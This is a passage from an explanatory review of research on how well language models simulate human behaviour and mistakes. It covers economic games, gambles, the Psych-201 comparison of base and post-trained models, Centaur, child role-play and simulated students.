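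Teo ran the game with six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds at every size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't contribute less when the prompt told them it was the final round. Raising the temperature made their choices more varied but didn't reproduce the decline. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a strategy that suits the type of game and stick to it, without working out their next move from what has happened.

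The contributions may also have stayed flat because the simulated players played only with one another, and a group without free-riders gives its members no reason to contribute less. Teo's paper is also a working draft based on one family of older models, and other models behave differently. Teo reports that Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least, and that models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. This last-round drop is closer to equilibrium play, but it still differs from the gradual decline seen in people.

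### Models that expect people to be rational

Gambles involve no opponent, so they make it easier to test what a model assumes about people. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone who always maximised expected value would choose it over a guaranteed $5. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 9,831 choices of this type.

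The researchers asked models to predict what a participant would choose, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlate with expected value and with people's choices. It also shows the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people who chose an option.

| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices | Mean squared error |
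|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | | |
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3 70B, with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.164 |

With reasoning, the models mostly predicted that people would maximise expected value. The results were similar when the models chose in a participant's place, where GPT-4o's correlation with expected value was 0.90. Reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices, but it also increased the error for Llama and GPT-4 Turbo, probably because models that reasoned gave the same answer every time on a given problem, while real participants were often split.

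Without reasoning, the models made different errors from those people make. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of decision-making to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes weighed the probabilities sensibly and sometimes ignored them, treating all outcomes as equally likely.

People who depart from expected value aren't necessarily making a mistake either. Someone who takes the certain $5 may dislike risk, much as someone who rejects $2 may dislike unfairness. Other departures are harder to defend as preferences, such as choosing differently when the same options are described as losses instead of gains. A faithful simulation has to reproduce both kinds, so the models' mismatch with people makes them less faithful even where people's choices are reasonable.

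Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people and closer to what people actually did. The model could therefore predict less rational choices, but it didn't do so for people.

The models in that study are from 2024, and newer ones follow expected value closely in their own choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it had a higher expected value than the alternative, and 3% of the time when it had a lower one. The older GPT-4o-mini took it 83% and 54% of the time in the same two cases. When the expected values were equal, GPT-5.2 leaned towards caution, choosing the gamble only 28% of the time. Both models answered as themselves and weren't simulating anyone.

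*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that most models matched or beat people's total scores in a betting task. But people adjusted how much risk they took as the odds changed, while the models bet in much the same way throughout.

### Reading people's choices backwards

Liu and colleagues then reversed the task and asked models to infer what someone likes from what they chose. Suppose a person takes candy X when they could have had candies A and B together. If A and B are worth 1 each to them, the quantal response formula with λ at 1 gives a 73% chance of this choice when X is worth 3 and a 27% chance when X is worth 1. The choice is 2.7 times as likely from someone who values X at 3 as from someone who values it at 1. If the alternative had been A alone, the ratio would be about 1.8, so giving up two candies is stronger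 evidence that the person likes X.

In an earlier experiment, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item. Their rankings correlated with a rational model's at 0.98. GPT-4o's rankings, made with reasoning, correlated with people's at 0.97. When the items were electric shocks, which people found harder to rank rationally than candies, the correlation was 0.87.

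So people also interpret others' choices as if others were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why simulated people can seem realistic even when they don't behave like real people. If so, asking people whether a simulated gambler is believable would be a poor test of whether it chooses as people do. The researchers did not ask people to predict choices in the gambles they gave the models, but they cite an earlier study in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were.

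## Are base models better at portraying mistakes than models trained as assistants?

Models trained as assistants produced nearly all the simulated players and gamblers in those experiments. Their poor match with people could come from post-training, as Aher and colleagues suspected when their simulated volunteers gave the exact melting point of aluminium. It could also come from a weakness that all language models share. Researchers can investigate this by testing a base model and an assistant built from it on the same human data.

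Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a dataset called Psych-201 to compare base models with models trained as assistants. It contains 25,906,599 responses that 208,021 people gave in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, whatever the person saw, and every response. In one experiment, participants press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. The person in the example transcript correctly presses R for "bunkpunk" but wrongly presses R for "seaplane".

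For each response, the model reads the transcript up to that point and predicts what the person did next. Its score is the negative log-likelihood of the actual response, so a model does well only if it predicts both people's mistakes and their correct answers.

The researchers tested three families of models, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, and compared each base model with its post-trained versions. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d:

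d = (average loss of post-trained model − average loss of base model) / standard deviation of the losses

The average d across experiments was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training that adds vision. All three are positive, which means post-training made the models worse at predicting people. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The best model overall was Qwen2.5-72B, which is from an older generation. Its developer has not released base models that large for its newest generations.

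The instruction-tuned models did even worse when the researchers switched to the chat format that assistants normally use. The base models' advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from the document format, even though continuing documents is what they learned to do.

### What a d of 0.11 means in practice

Psychologists conventionally treat even a d of 0.2 as small. Converting these figures into probabilities requires knowing how much the losses vary. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives an idea of this because it reports both d and the raw losses for two comparisons. A difference in loss of 0.14 corresponded to a d of 0.20 on one large set of experiments, and a difference of 0.27 corresponded to a d of 0.23 on logic problems.

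If losses vary by similar amounts in Psych-201, instruction tuning raises the loss by roughly 0.08 to 0.13 per response, which lowers the probability the model gives to a person's actual response by about 7–12%. Where the base model gives that response 50%, the instruction-tuned model would typically give it 44–46%. For reasoning models, the probability falls by about 9–15%.

The difference therefore hardly matters for predicting a single response, but it adds up over a whole session. Because the instruction-tuned model's loss is 0.08 higher per response, the base model assigns about 3,000 times (e⁸) as much probability to a session of 100 responses.

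These averages don't measure errors separately. Many of the tasks in Psych-201 have no correct answer, such as saying which word another word brings to mind. So the results show that base models predict people's behaviour better overall, but not how much better they predict mistakes. Researchers could measure that by scoring the models only on the responses that people got wrong.

### Where the gap is widest

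The effect appeared in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives averages from the study's chart, with a d of 0.18 for psycholinguistics, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. The researchers suggest that base models do well at psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, because they are models of human language. In reasoning tasks, people rely on rules of thumb and have biases, which base models may pick up from text. Post-training that rewards correct answers may then overwrite these tendencies.

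The reasoning tasks, which include logic problems and spotting phishing emails, are the most relevant to mistakes. The small gap for economic games fits the earlier finding that people's choices in them often reflect preferences, so there may be fewer errors for post-training to remove.

The gap has also grown over time. In the Qwen family, the average d for instruction tuning was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the newest assistants aren't necessarily worse than older ones. They may have stayed the same or improved more slowly than their base models. The trend comes from a single developer, which may have changed its post-training in ways that others did not.

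### Is post-training just making models too certain?

Post-training tends to make models more certain of their answers, and excess certainty alone raises the loss. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.67, while one that assigns 95% to A has a loss of 1.23. Both models assign A the higher probability, though, so both would predict 60% of people's choices correctly.

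Extra certainty doesn't fully explain why post-trained models predict people less well than base models. Binz and colleagues found that, in experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models were also less accurate at picking people's most likely choice. Extra certainty alone would not have lowered that accuracy, so post-training must also have changed which response the models expected. The researchers did not measure how much each change contributes. One way to find out would be to adjust each post-trained model's temperature until it predicts people as well as it can, then see how much of the gap is left.

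### Does it help to describe the person?

Binz and colleagues also tested persona prompts. Before each transcript, they added a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions ranged from a slight loss for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct (d = −0.02) to a slight gain for Llama3.1-70B (d = 0.02). The benefit was just as small in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

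The design may partly explain this. By the time a model predicts a person's fiftieth response, it has read the previous 49, which probably reveal more about how that person behaves than their age does. A persona could matter more without such a record, for example when a user asks the model to play a ten-year-old. Scoring only each participant's first few responses would test this.

The kind of information matters too. In Park and colleagues' survey simulations, demographic details hardly improved on always guessing the most common answer, but a two-hour interview combined with the person's other survey answers helped a lot. A persona prompt that describes a specific misconception is more informative than one that gives an age, because it specifies which mistakes to make.

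### Training a model to predict people

Post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues made Centaur, which did poorly on the 11–20 game and the reworded moral scenarios discussed earlier, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on human responses. Those responses came from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

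The researchers kept Llama's original weights fixed and added a pair of small matrices, L₁ and L₂, to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the input to the layer, Y is its output, W contains the original weights and α scales the additions. If a layer turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192 others, W has about 67 million entries, while L₁ and L₂ together have only about 131,000 because the researchers set their inner width to 8. The additions increased the whole model's parameter count by 0.15%.

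Centaur's training loss counted only the tokens of people's responses, so the model learned to predict what people did, whether or not it was correct, whereas an assistant's training favours answers that are correct or that raters like. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on data kept out of training. The last column is for cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists developed for particular tasks.

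| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, Centaur improved by an average d of 0.28, twice the loss from reasoning training. The standard error was 0.10, so the true improvement could plausibly be between about 0.08 and 0.48. Binz and colleagues conclude that post-training can make models more human-like, and that the loss in ordinary assistants comes from optimising only for correct answers. When researchers fine-tuned simulated pupils on real tutoring chats, their errors also matched those of real pupils more often, though the rate stayed low.

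### What Centaur's critics dispute

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts a person's next choice from their real choices so far. Simulating a participant is harder, because the model has to produce a whole session from its own earlier choices. Suppose people repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A model that ignores the task and always gives a repeat a probability of 0.8 will have a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing at random between two options. But when it simulates a whole session, it will usually repeat its own last choice, whether or not that choice was rewarded.

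*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) discusses Xie and Zhu's (2025) suggestion that Centaur relies on a shortcut of this kind. In the strongest version of this hypothesis, a person's past choices contain everything needed to predict the next one, so Centaur could ignore the instructions, the material shown and the feedback. The test in the 2026 paper is designed for a different version, in which the model finds the choice from the recurring layout of the transcript without using what the statements mean. Liu and Ding also question whether Centaur understands instructions in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025).

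Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices in three experiments. In a game of choosing between two options with uncertain rewards, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar option about as much as they did. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, compared Centaur with models built for particular tasks, both at predicting people's behaviour and at generating its own. As their title suggests, they don't think it is ready to stand in for human participants.

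Centaur can also perform better than the people it simulates. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. Forgetting digits is one of the most predictable human errors, so recalling too many is a form of hyper-accuracy that training on millions of human choices did not remove.

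Other critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour but deny that it explains it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and the same method could fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicts people better than it predicts an artificial agent in the same economic games, with 64% accuracy against 35%. This shows that Centaur learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection about mechanisms.

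When a model portrays mistakes, matching human behaviour matters more than explaining it. A teacher who needs a realistic pupil can use a simulation without knowing how it works. Some researchers have found Centaur useful as a stand-in for people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed fifty experiments, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The theories were then checked against ten experiments with real people, and the researchers report that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans.

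### Earlier comparisons

Well before Psych-201, researchers had noticed that assistants were becoming less human-like. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. GPT-3 made these errors much as people do, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

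The newer models differed from GPT-3 in more than post-training, so post-training may not explain the change. Hagendorff and Fabi studied the models answering as themselves, and an assistant that gets the bat-and-ball question right might still say 10 cents if asked to play someone who answers in a hurry.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) compared base and tuned versions more directly, using reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict, so researchers can test how well a model's surprisal, its log loss on each word, accounts for the extra time.

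In tests of 26 models on two collections of reading data, instruction tuning had mixed effects. It tended to make LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 worse at explaining reading times, while Falcon models improved somewhat. On eye-tracking data, for example, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's score fell from 10.33 to 8.97, while the score of the Falcon model of the same size rose from 9.08 to 11.18.

The researchers note that Falcon's developers used supervised tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which might explain the difference, though the models also differ in other ways. They also found that base models matched human reading less well as they got better at predicting the next word. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 177 million parameters, did better than any of the LLaMA-2 models. This limits the advantage of base models, because a model trained on far more text than any person has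 read will predict words more easily than people do. Psych-201 shows the opposite trend across generations of Qwen, but it measures responses to many kinds of task rather than reading speed.

### Assistants in the role of a child

Users who want a simulated child usually ask an assistant to play one, and some studies suggest that this can work. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. The parent then asks where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't yet take into account that Maxi didn't see the move. Most children correctly say the cupboard by four and a half.

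When simulating older children, the models answered correctly more often and used longer sentences, broadly as real children do. But GPT-4 often answered the chocolate question correctly even when it played a one-year-old. In one case, it replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a toddler but is the correct answer. Real children don't reliably get this right until about the age of four.

The researchers also tried asking the model to first explain, as an expert, how children come to understand other people's beliefs, and then play the child. In one of these conversations, a simulated two-year-old said "Cupboard!", and the model added a note that a child this young doesn't realise Maxi is unaware of the move and would therefore choose the cupboard. The model described the misconception correctly, but a child who had it would choose the drawer.

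Another prompt gave no age and started with about 100 lines of a real child's conversation, much like the documents a base model learns to continue. Milička and colleagues judged this the most effective way to evoke a particular age, although GPT-4 was again too accurate. They suspect post-training caused this, but could not test it because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's base model. They also compared the models with children only indirectly, using published studies of similar tasks, and the Maxi story is famous enough that the models had probably read about it.

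Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, found another trend that resembles real development, in which children explore more than adults. They asked Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, to play people aged 2 to 60 in a game of repeatedly choosing between two options with unknown rewards. Between the ages of 2 and 20, older characters explored less and more often chose the option that had given the best rewards. The trend was small, and no children played the same game, so the study shows that the model's behavior changed with age in the right direction but not that it matched any age.

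More recent tests of knowledge and skill are less encouraging. Srivatsa and colleagues found that the strongest models scored almost as highly when playing an average pupil as when answering normally. The Decoder mentions a study in which telling models to answer as weak or strong learners changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Assistants seem to change how a character talks more easily than what the character gets right.

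### A base model that speaks and an assistant that supervises

As simulators, base models can wander off the subject and, over a long conversation, lose track of what their character wants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tandem model, in which a base model writes several possible replies and an instruction-tuned model chooses one. The tuned model can't rewrite a reply, so the wording always comes from the base model.

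Their case for base models starts from the idea that a reply u depends on the conversation so far, c, and on the speaker's state z, which includes their beliefs, goals and mood:

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(u | c, z), summed over possible speakers

A base model starts with a mixture of possible speakers and narrows it down as it reads more text, as in the example of the unsigned answer sheets. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning replaces this mixture with a single assistant personality that hardly depends on the conversation.

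The study compared seven base models, of 7 to 24 billion parameters, with their tuned versions on five collections of English conversations. One measure, MAUVE, scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones, from 0 to 1. For the larger models, base versions scored 0.95 to 0.97, tuned versions scored substantially lower, and the tandem model scored about the same as the base versions. The tandem model also did best at matching the order in which people make requests, give information and so on. In a conversation about planning a trip, a real traveller answered a greeting by saying that they were fine, and so did the base model. The tuned model replied with a list of preferences for the trip. On average, tuned models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did.

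These tests measure whether a simulated person talks like a real one, not whether they make the same mistakes. Kang and colleagues give no figures on mistakes, but they say that base and tuned models both struggle to "unknow" what they know, so it is hard to get either to fail as a less knowledgeable person would. Base models can reproduce many typical false beliefs and faulty methods, but usually at a lower rate than people. So choosing a base model should do more to match the kinds of mistakes people make than how often they make them.

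Adding a supervisor could make this worse. Suppose a base model makes a pupil's typical error in 30% of its replies, and the supervisor picks the most correct of eight replies. The error survives only if all eight contain it, which happens less than 0.01% of the time. The supervisor therefore has to select replies for how well they suit the speaker, not for correctness.

Kang and colleagues are exploring a supervisor for a base model that plays a character. When a reply uses a certain fact or method, the supervisor would estimate the probability that someone with the character's background knows it, and accept the reply with that probability. If it rejected the reply, the base model would try again, with an instruction not to use that fact or method.

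The supervisor's acceptance rate has to account for the base model's own errors. Suppose 40% of pupils can solve a problem and the base model solves it 80% of the time. If the supervisor accepts 40% of the correct solutions and all second attempts fail, the simulated pupils will succeed only 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4). The supervisor would have to accept half of the correct solutions to reach 40%.

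A supervisor would also need to know that 40% of pupils can solve the problem. When Acquaye and colleagues asked a model directly what percentage of pupils would get a maths question right, its answers were almost unrelated to the real results. The supervisor would probably need data from real pupils to do better.

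## Why do models fail to reproduce human mistakes?

A supervisor that throws out some correct answers would make a simulated class less accurate, but it wouldn't show why the class was too accurate. Suppose a model plays a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. The pupil would answer 63 to 182 − 125, but the model gives the correct answer, 57. There are at least seven possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

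Some possible explanations concern training. Developers may have rewarded correct answers so often that the model gives them in any role. Post-training may have concentrated probability on whichever answer was already most likely, right or wrong. Or written text may give 57 as the answer to this sum more often than pupils do, because editors and answer keys remove errors.

Models may also fail because the prompt gives too little information about the pupil. A model may predict a mistake but not which one. If it assigns a weak pupil a 40% chance of giving the correct answer, 57, and a 6% chance of giving each of ten wrong numbers, 57 is still the most likely single answer. Or the model may treat the sum as a question to answer correctly, and use the description of the pupil only to set the style of its reply. Finally, it may start with the pupil's method and drift back to the correct one,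 because it continues from its own output and small deviations add up.

| Explanation | Result that sets it apart | Evidence from experiments already described |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training rewards correct answers | An assistant loses the errors its base model makes but keeps differences of taste | On Psych-201, post-training did more damage in reasoning tasks than in economic games |
| Post-training narrows the range of outputs | Answers are too uniform even on matters of opinion, and a higher temperature restores the match | Post-trained models were also worse at picking people's likeliest choice, which narrowing alone can't cause |
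| Written text is more accurate than people | The base model misses the error too, especially if people rarely write it down | Base models show typical false beliefs less often than people do, and GPT-4's chess data left out weak players |
| The prompt says too little | A fuller description of the person repairs the match | A summary of a pupil's own errors raised GPT-4.1's rate of matching errors from 2% to 19% |
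| The model can't tell which error to make | It forecasts the error as badly as it plays it | Simulated pupils' commonest wrong answer matched the real one on only 31–47% of questions |
| The model reads the prompt as a request for the right answer | Asking what the person would say brings the errors back | Characters leaked hidden facts most when the companion asked what the speakers had said |
| Small deviations accumulate | The first answer matches and later ones drift | Simulated volunteers gave the exact melting point of aluminium in reply to a single question |

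Most of those experiments changed several things at once. Studies that keep the model fixed and change only the task or the settings make it easier to tell the explanations apart.

### Forecasting a mistake and then making it

A model that has no information about which mistake people make should fail both when it predicts their answers and when it answers in their place. If it predicts their answers well but simulates them badly, it has the information but doesn't use it in the simulation.

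Studies of opinion surveys were the first to find a gap between how accurately models can describe a group's opinions and how accurately they can simulate its answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models estimated a group's opinions more accurately by writing out percentages than by producing sample answers, and called this a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured the gap on the World Values Survey by telling three open models to answer as a typical person from each of 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' stated percentages scored 0.843–0.875, while the probabilities they gave to their own answers scored 0.765–0.804. The two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of questions.

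Most of the gap was in the spread of the answers. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77, while the models' own answers had entropies between 0.17 and 0.51. The most likely answer was about as close to people's under either method. Opinions have no correct answer, so a reward for correctness can't easily explain this gap, but a narrowing of the models' answers can. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for most general-purpose models. Centaur, which learned from people's choices, showed the reverse, ranking second-best when researchers sampled its answers and last when it stated the distribution.

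*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for mistakes. It used one model, Qwen3.5-397B, in two ways. In the role-play versions, the model answered as the student. In the forecasting version, it first predicted, in the third person, how the student would handle the question, including any error and the step where it would occur. Software turned the prediction into rules for the answer, such as "one concrete error at this step", and the model then wrote the answer.

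In one question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15, so the correct average speed is 12 metres a minute. The forecast was that the student being simulated would average the two speeds and get 12.5, and the model answered 12.5. All three role-play versions answered 12. The real student got the question wrong, but the dataset doesn't record their answer.

The table shows the share of correct answers on a Brazilian school-leaving science exam and on Chinese third-grade maths questions, with students grouped by their real results.

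| Students | Real | Role-play, three versions | Forecasting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, weakest third | 22% | 78–83% | 15% |
| Brazil, middle third | 39% | 80–83% | 39% |
| Brazil, strongest third | 61% | 82–83% | 68% |
| China, weakest third | 74% | 49–50% | 74% |
| China, middle third | 85% | 49–50% | 84% |
| China, strongest third | 93% | 49–50% | 92% |

One role-play version received the same description of the student as the forecasting version, so a lack of information can't explain the gap between them. When Jiang and colleagues kept the description but removed the prediction step, the simulated average on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, while the real average was 39%. The constraints mattered less, but the forecasting method still differs from role-play in more than the wording of the request.

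The forecasts predicted each student's level well but did poorly at predicting which questions the student would miss. On the Chinese questions, the forecasting version and the real student were both right or both wrong 75% of the time. A simulator that answered everything correctly would have matched the students 83% of the time, since that is the share of answers they got right. On the Brazilian exam, agreement was 63%, and a simulator that got everything wrong would have reached 61%. Changing the task to forecasting removes the excess accuracy, but models still struggle to predict which errors a person will make.

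Jiang and colleagues also tested tutoring conversations. Where the real pupil made an error, the role-play versions replied without one 82–93% of the time. Each reply continued the real conversation, not the model's own earlier replies, so accumulated deviations can't explain the missing errors. The forecasting version reproduced the type, step and mechanism of 31.5% of the real errors in one collection and 56.5% in the other, compared with at most 17.2% and 11.0% for role-play. In the second collection, though, only about a quarter of the forecasting version's errors matched a real one.

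Asking a model to play a person sometimes works better than asking it to forecast what people will do, as Acquaye and colleagues found when they used models to judge how hard questions are. For either approach, the model may first need to be told the common errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 produced implausible mixtures of programming bugs on its own, but realistic ones when the prompt described the usual errors and their frequencies.

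### Asking for poor answers

Researchers can also ask a model for mistakes of any kind, without requiring them to match a particular person's. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, told seven models to answer 100 school maths problems as a pupil who consistently scores below average. The prompt listed the pupil's difficulties, asked for realistic mistakes and required a comment explaining each one. In some runs the researchers added a worked example with a wrong answer, and in others they asked the model to revise its answer to fit the pupil better.

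| Model | Answering as itself | Asked for poor answers | With a wrong worked example | After reviewing its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 68.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 74.0% |
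| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Any wrong answer would have satisfied the prompt, so missing information about the pupil can't explain o1's failure to give one. That leaves two possible explanations, a trained preference for correct answers and drift back to correct reasoning partway through an answer. There is some evidence of drift, since the models often made an arithmetic mistake and then corrected it, o1 most of all. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that training models to check their work causes this. o1 did write more hesitantly, but its reasoning still led to the right number.

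These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers were testing whether models follow an unusual instruction, not whether the mistakes were realistic. Claude's fall to 27% after a review isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model can overdo its imitation of a weak student and miss problems the student would solve, a failure *StudentSim* also describes.

A predictor should do worse after seeing a worked example with a wrong answer, or hardly change if the prompt has already said that the pupil is weak. Instead, four models became more accurate, Claude by 19 points, and only two became less accurate. Wrong answers did lower accuracy in the experiments by Nam and colleagues, but the models could copy those answers. Here the models saw only one example, on a different problem, which the researchers took from whichever model had played the weak pupil best. Neither experiment is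 the test that Pfau and Perez proposed.

*KnowledgeGain* (2026) separates some of the other explanations by adding one feature at a time to a simulated reader of science news.

| Simulated reader | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Adding personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Adding a limit on memory | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
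| Adding a "don't know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| Adding stated probabilities for possible answers | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Describing the reader made almost no difference. The "don't know" option removed many correct answers, which suggests that the model had given them partly because the format required an answer. But it also cut wrong answers from 22.4% to 8.5%, because the simulated readers chose "don't know" where people would have guessed wrong. Wrong answers became more common again only when the model had to state probabilities, much as the survey studies suggest. The features came in a fixed order, so each feature's effect could differ in another order.

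Telling a model what score to get doesn't solve the problem either. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tests simulated readers with a prompt that asks for about 65–70% accuracy, and includes a control that changes randomly chosen right answers to wrong ones until the average equals the real students' 68.7%. The paper concludes that matching students' accuracy isn't enough to simulate them faithfully.

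### How much a higher temperature can repair

Raising the temperature can undo overconfidence caused by post-training, but it can't change how a model ranks the answers, because temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are and never their order. In the earlier four-option example, simulator Y chose the correct answer A 90% of the time, while 45% of people chose B. No temperature would make Y choose B most often. At a temperature of 5, Y would choose A 40% of the time, as people do, but it would choose B only 24% of the time and C or D 35% of the time, whereas 15% of people chose C or D.

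*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) measures how much closer adjusting the temperature can bring a model's answers to people's. The average Wasserstein distance between a Llama model's answers and people's was 0.22. Using one temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. The second method is impractical because it requires the human answers to every question, and it still left about half of the mismatch. Fine-tuning on human answers brought the distance to 0.13 on new questions without any change of temperature.

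Raising the temperature sometimes has almost no effect. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that a model's answers barely varied at any temperature from 0 to 2, because almost all the probability was on one response. On school test questions, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that larger models concentrated more on a single option and needed higher temperatures to approach students' answers. Raising the temperature worked better in the business experiments in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, where it spread the answers out, brought them closer to people's and, in one experiment, recovered an effect that the model had missed at the default setting.

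Nor are models always too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two independent answers coincide:

R = Σ q(x)² / Σ p(x)²

Here q is the model's distribution and p is people's, so an R above 1 means the model's answers repeat more often than people's do. On three opinion surveys, three of four small assistants had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming tasks, where R was based on similarity instead of exact matches, it ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models, so some varied more than people. Fine-tuning on human answers moved R closer to 1, whether it started above or below.

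A model can have an R of 1 without making the same mistakes as people. Simulator X chose A 40% of the time, as people did, and has an R of exactly 1, even though it swapped the shares of B and D.

### Reasoning about the person or about the problem

Extended reasoning gives a model room to work out what a person would get wrong, but also to solve the problem itself. *OmniSimulator* (2026) compares versions of Qwen with and without thinking at simulating users' behaviour, and reports little or no consistent gain from thinking and sometimes worse results. The models' reasoning often consisted of generic justifications or shallow guesses, with no attempt to reconstruct the user's state of mind.

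That comparison doesn't isolate mistakes. Reasoning made models' predictions of people's decisions about gambles too rational, but it helped Qwen3.8-27B keep a character's replies from including speech the character couldn't hear. Withholding a fact takes one decision, whereas portraying a misconception requires following a faulty method at every step without correcting it.

What a model reasons about may matter more than how much it reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more mistakes after it reviewed whether its answer suited the pupil, and the predictions in *HACHIMI-II* also involved reasoning about the student. To test this directly, researchers could give one model questions with known human errors, turn its thinking on and off, and direct that thinking at either the student or the problem. None of these studies did all of that.

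### Good predictors can be bad simulators

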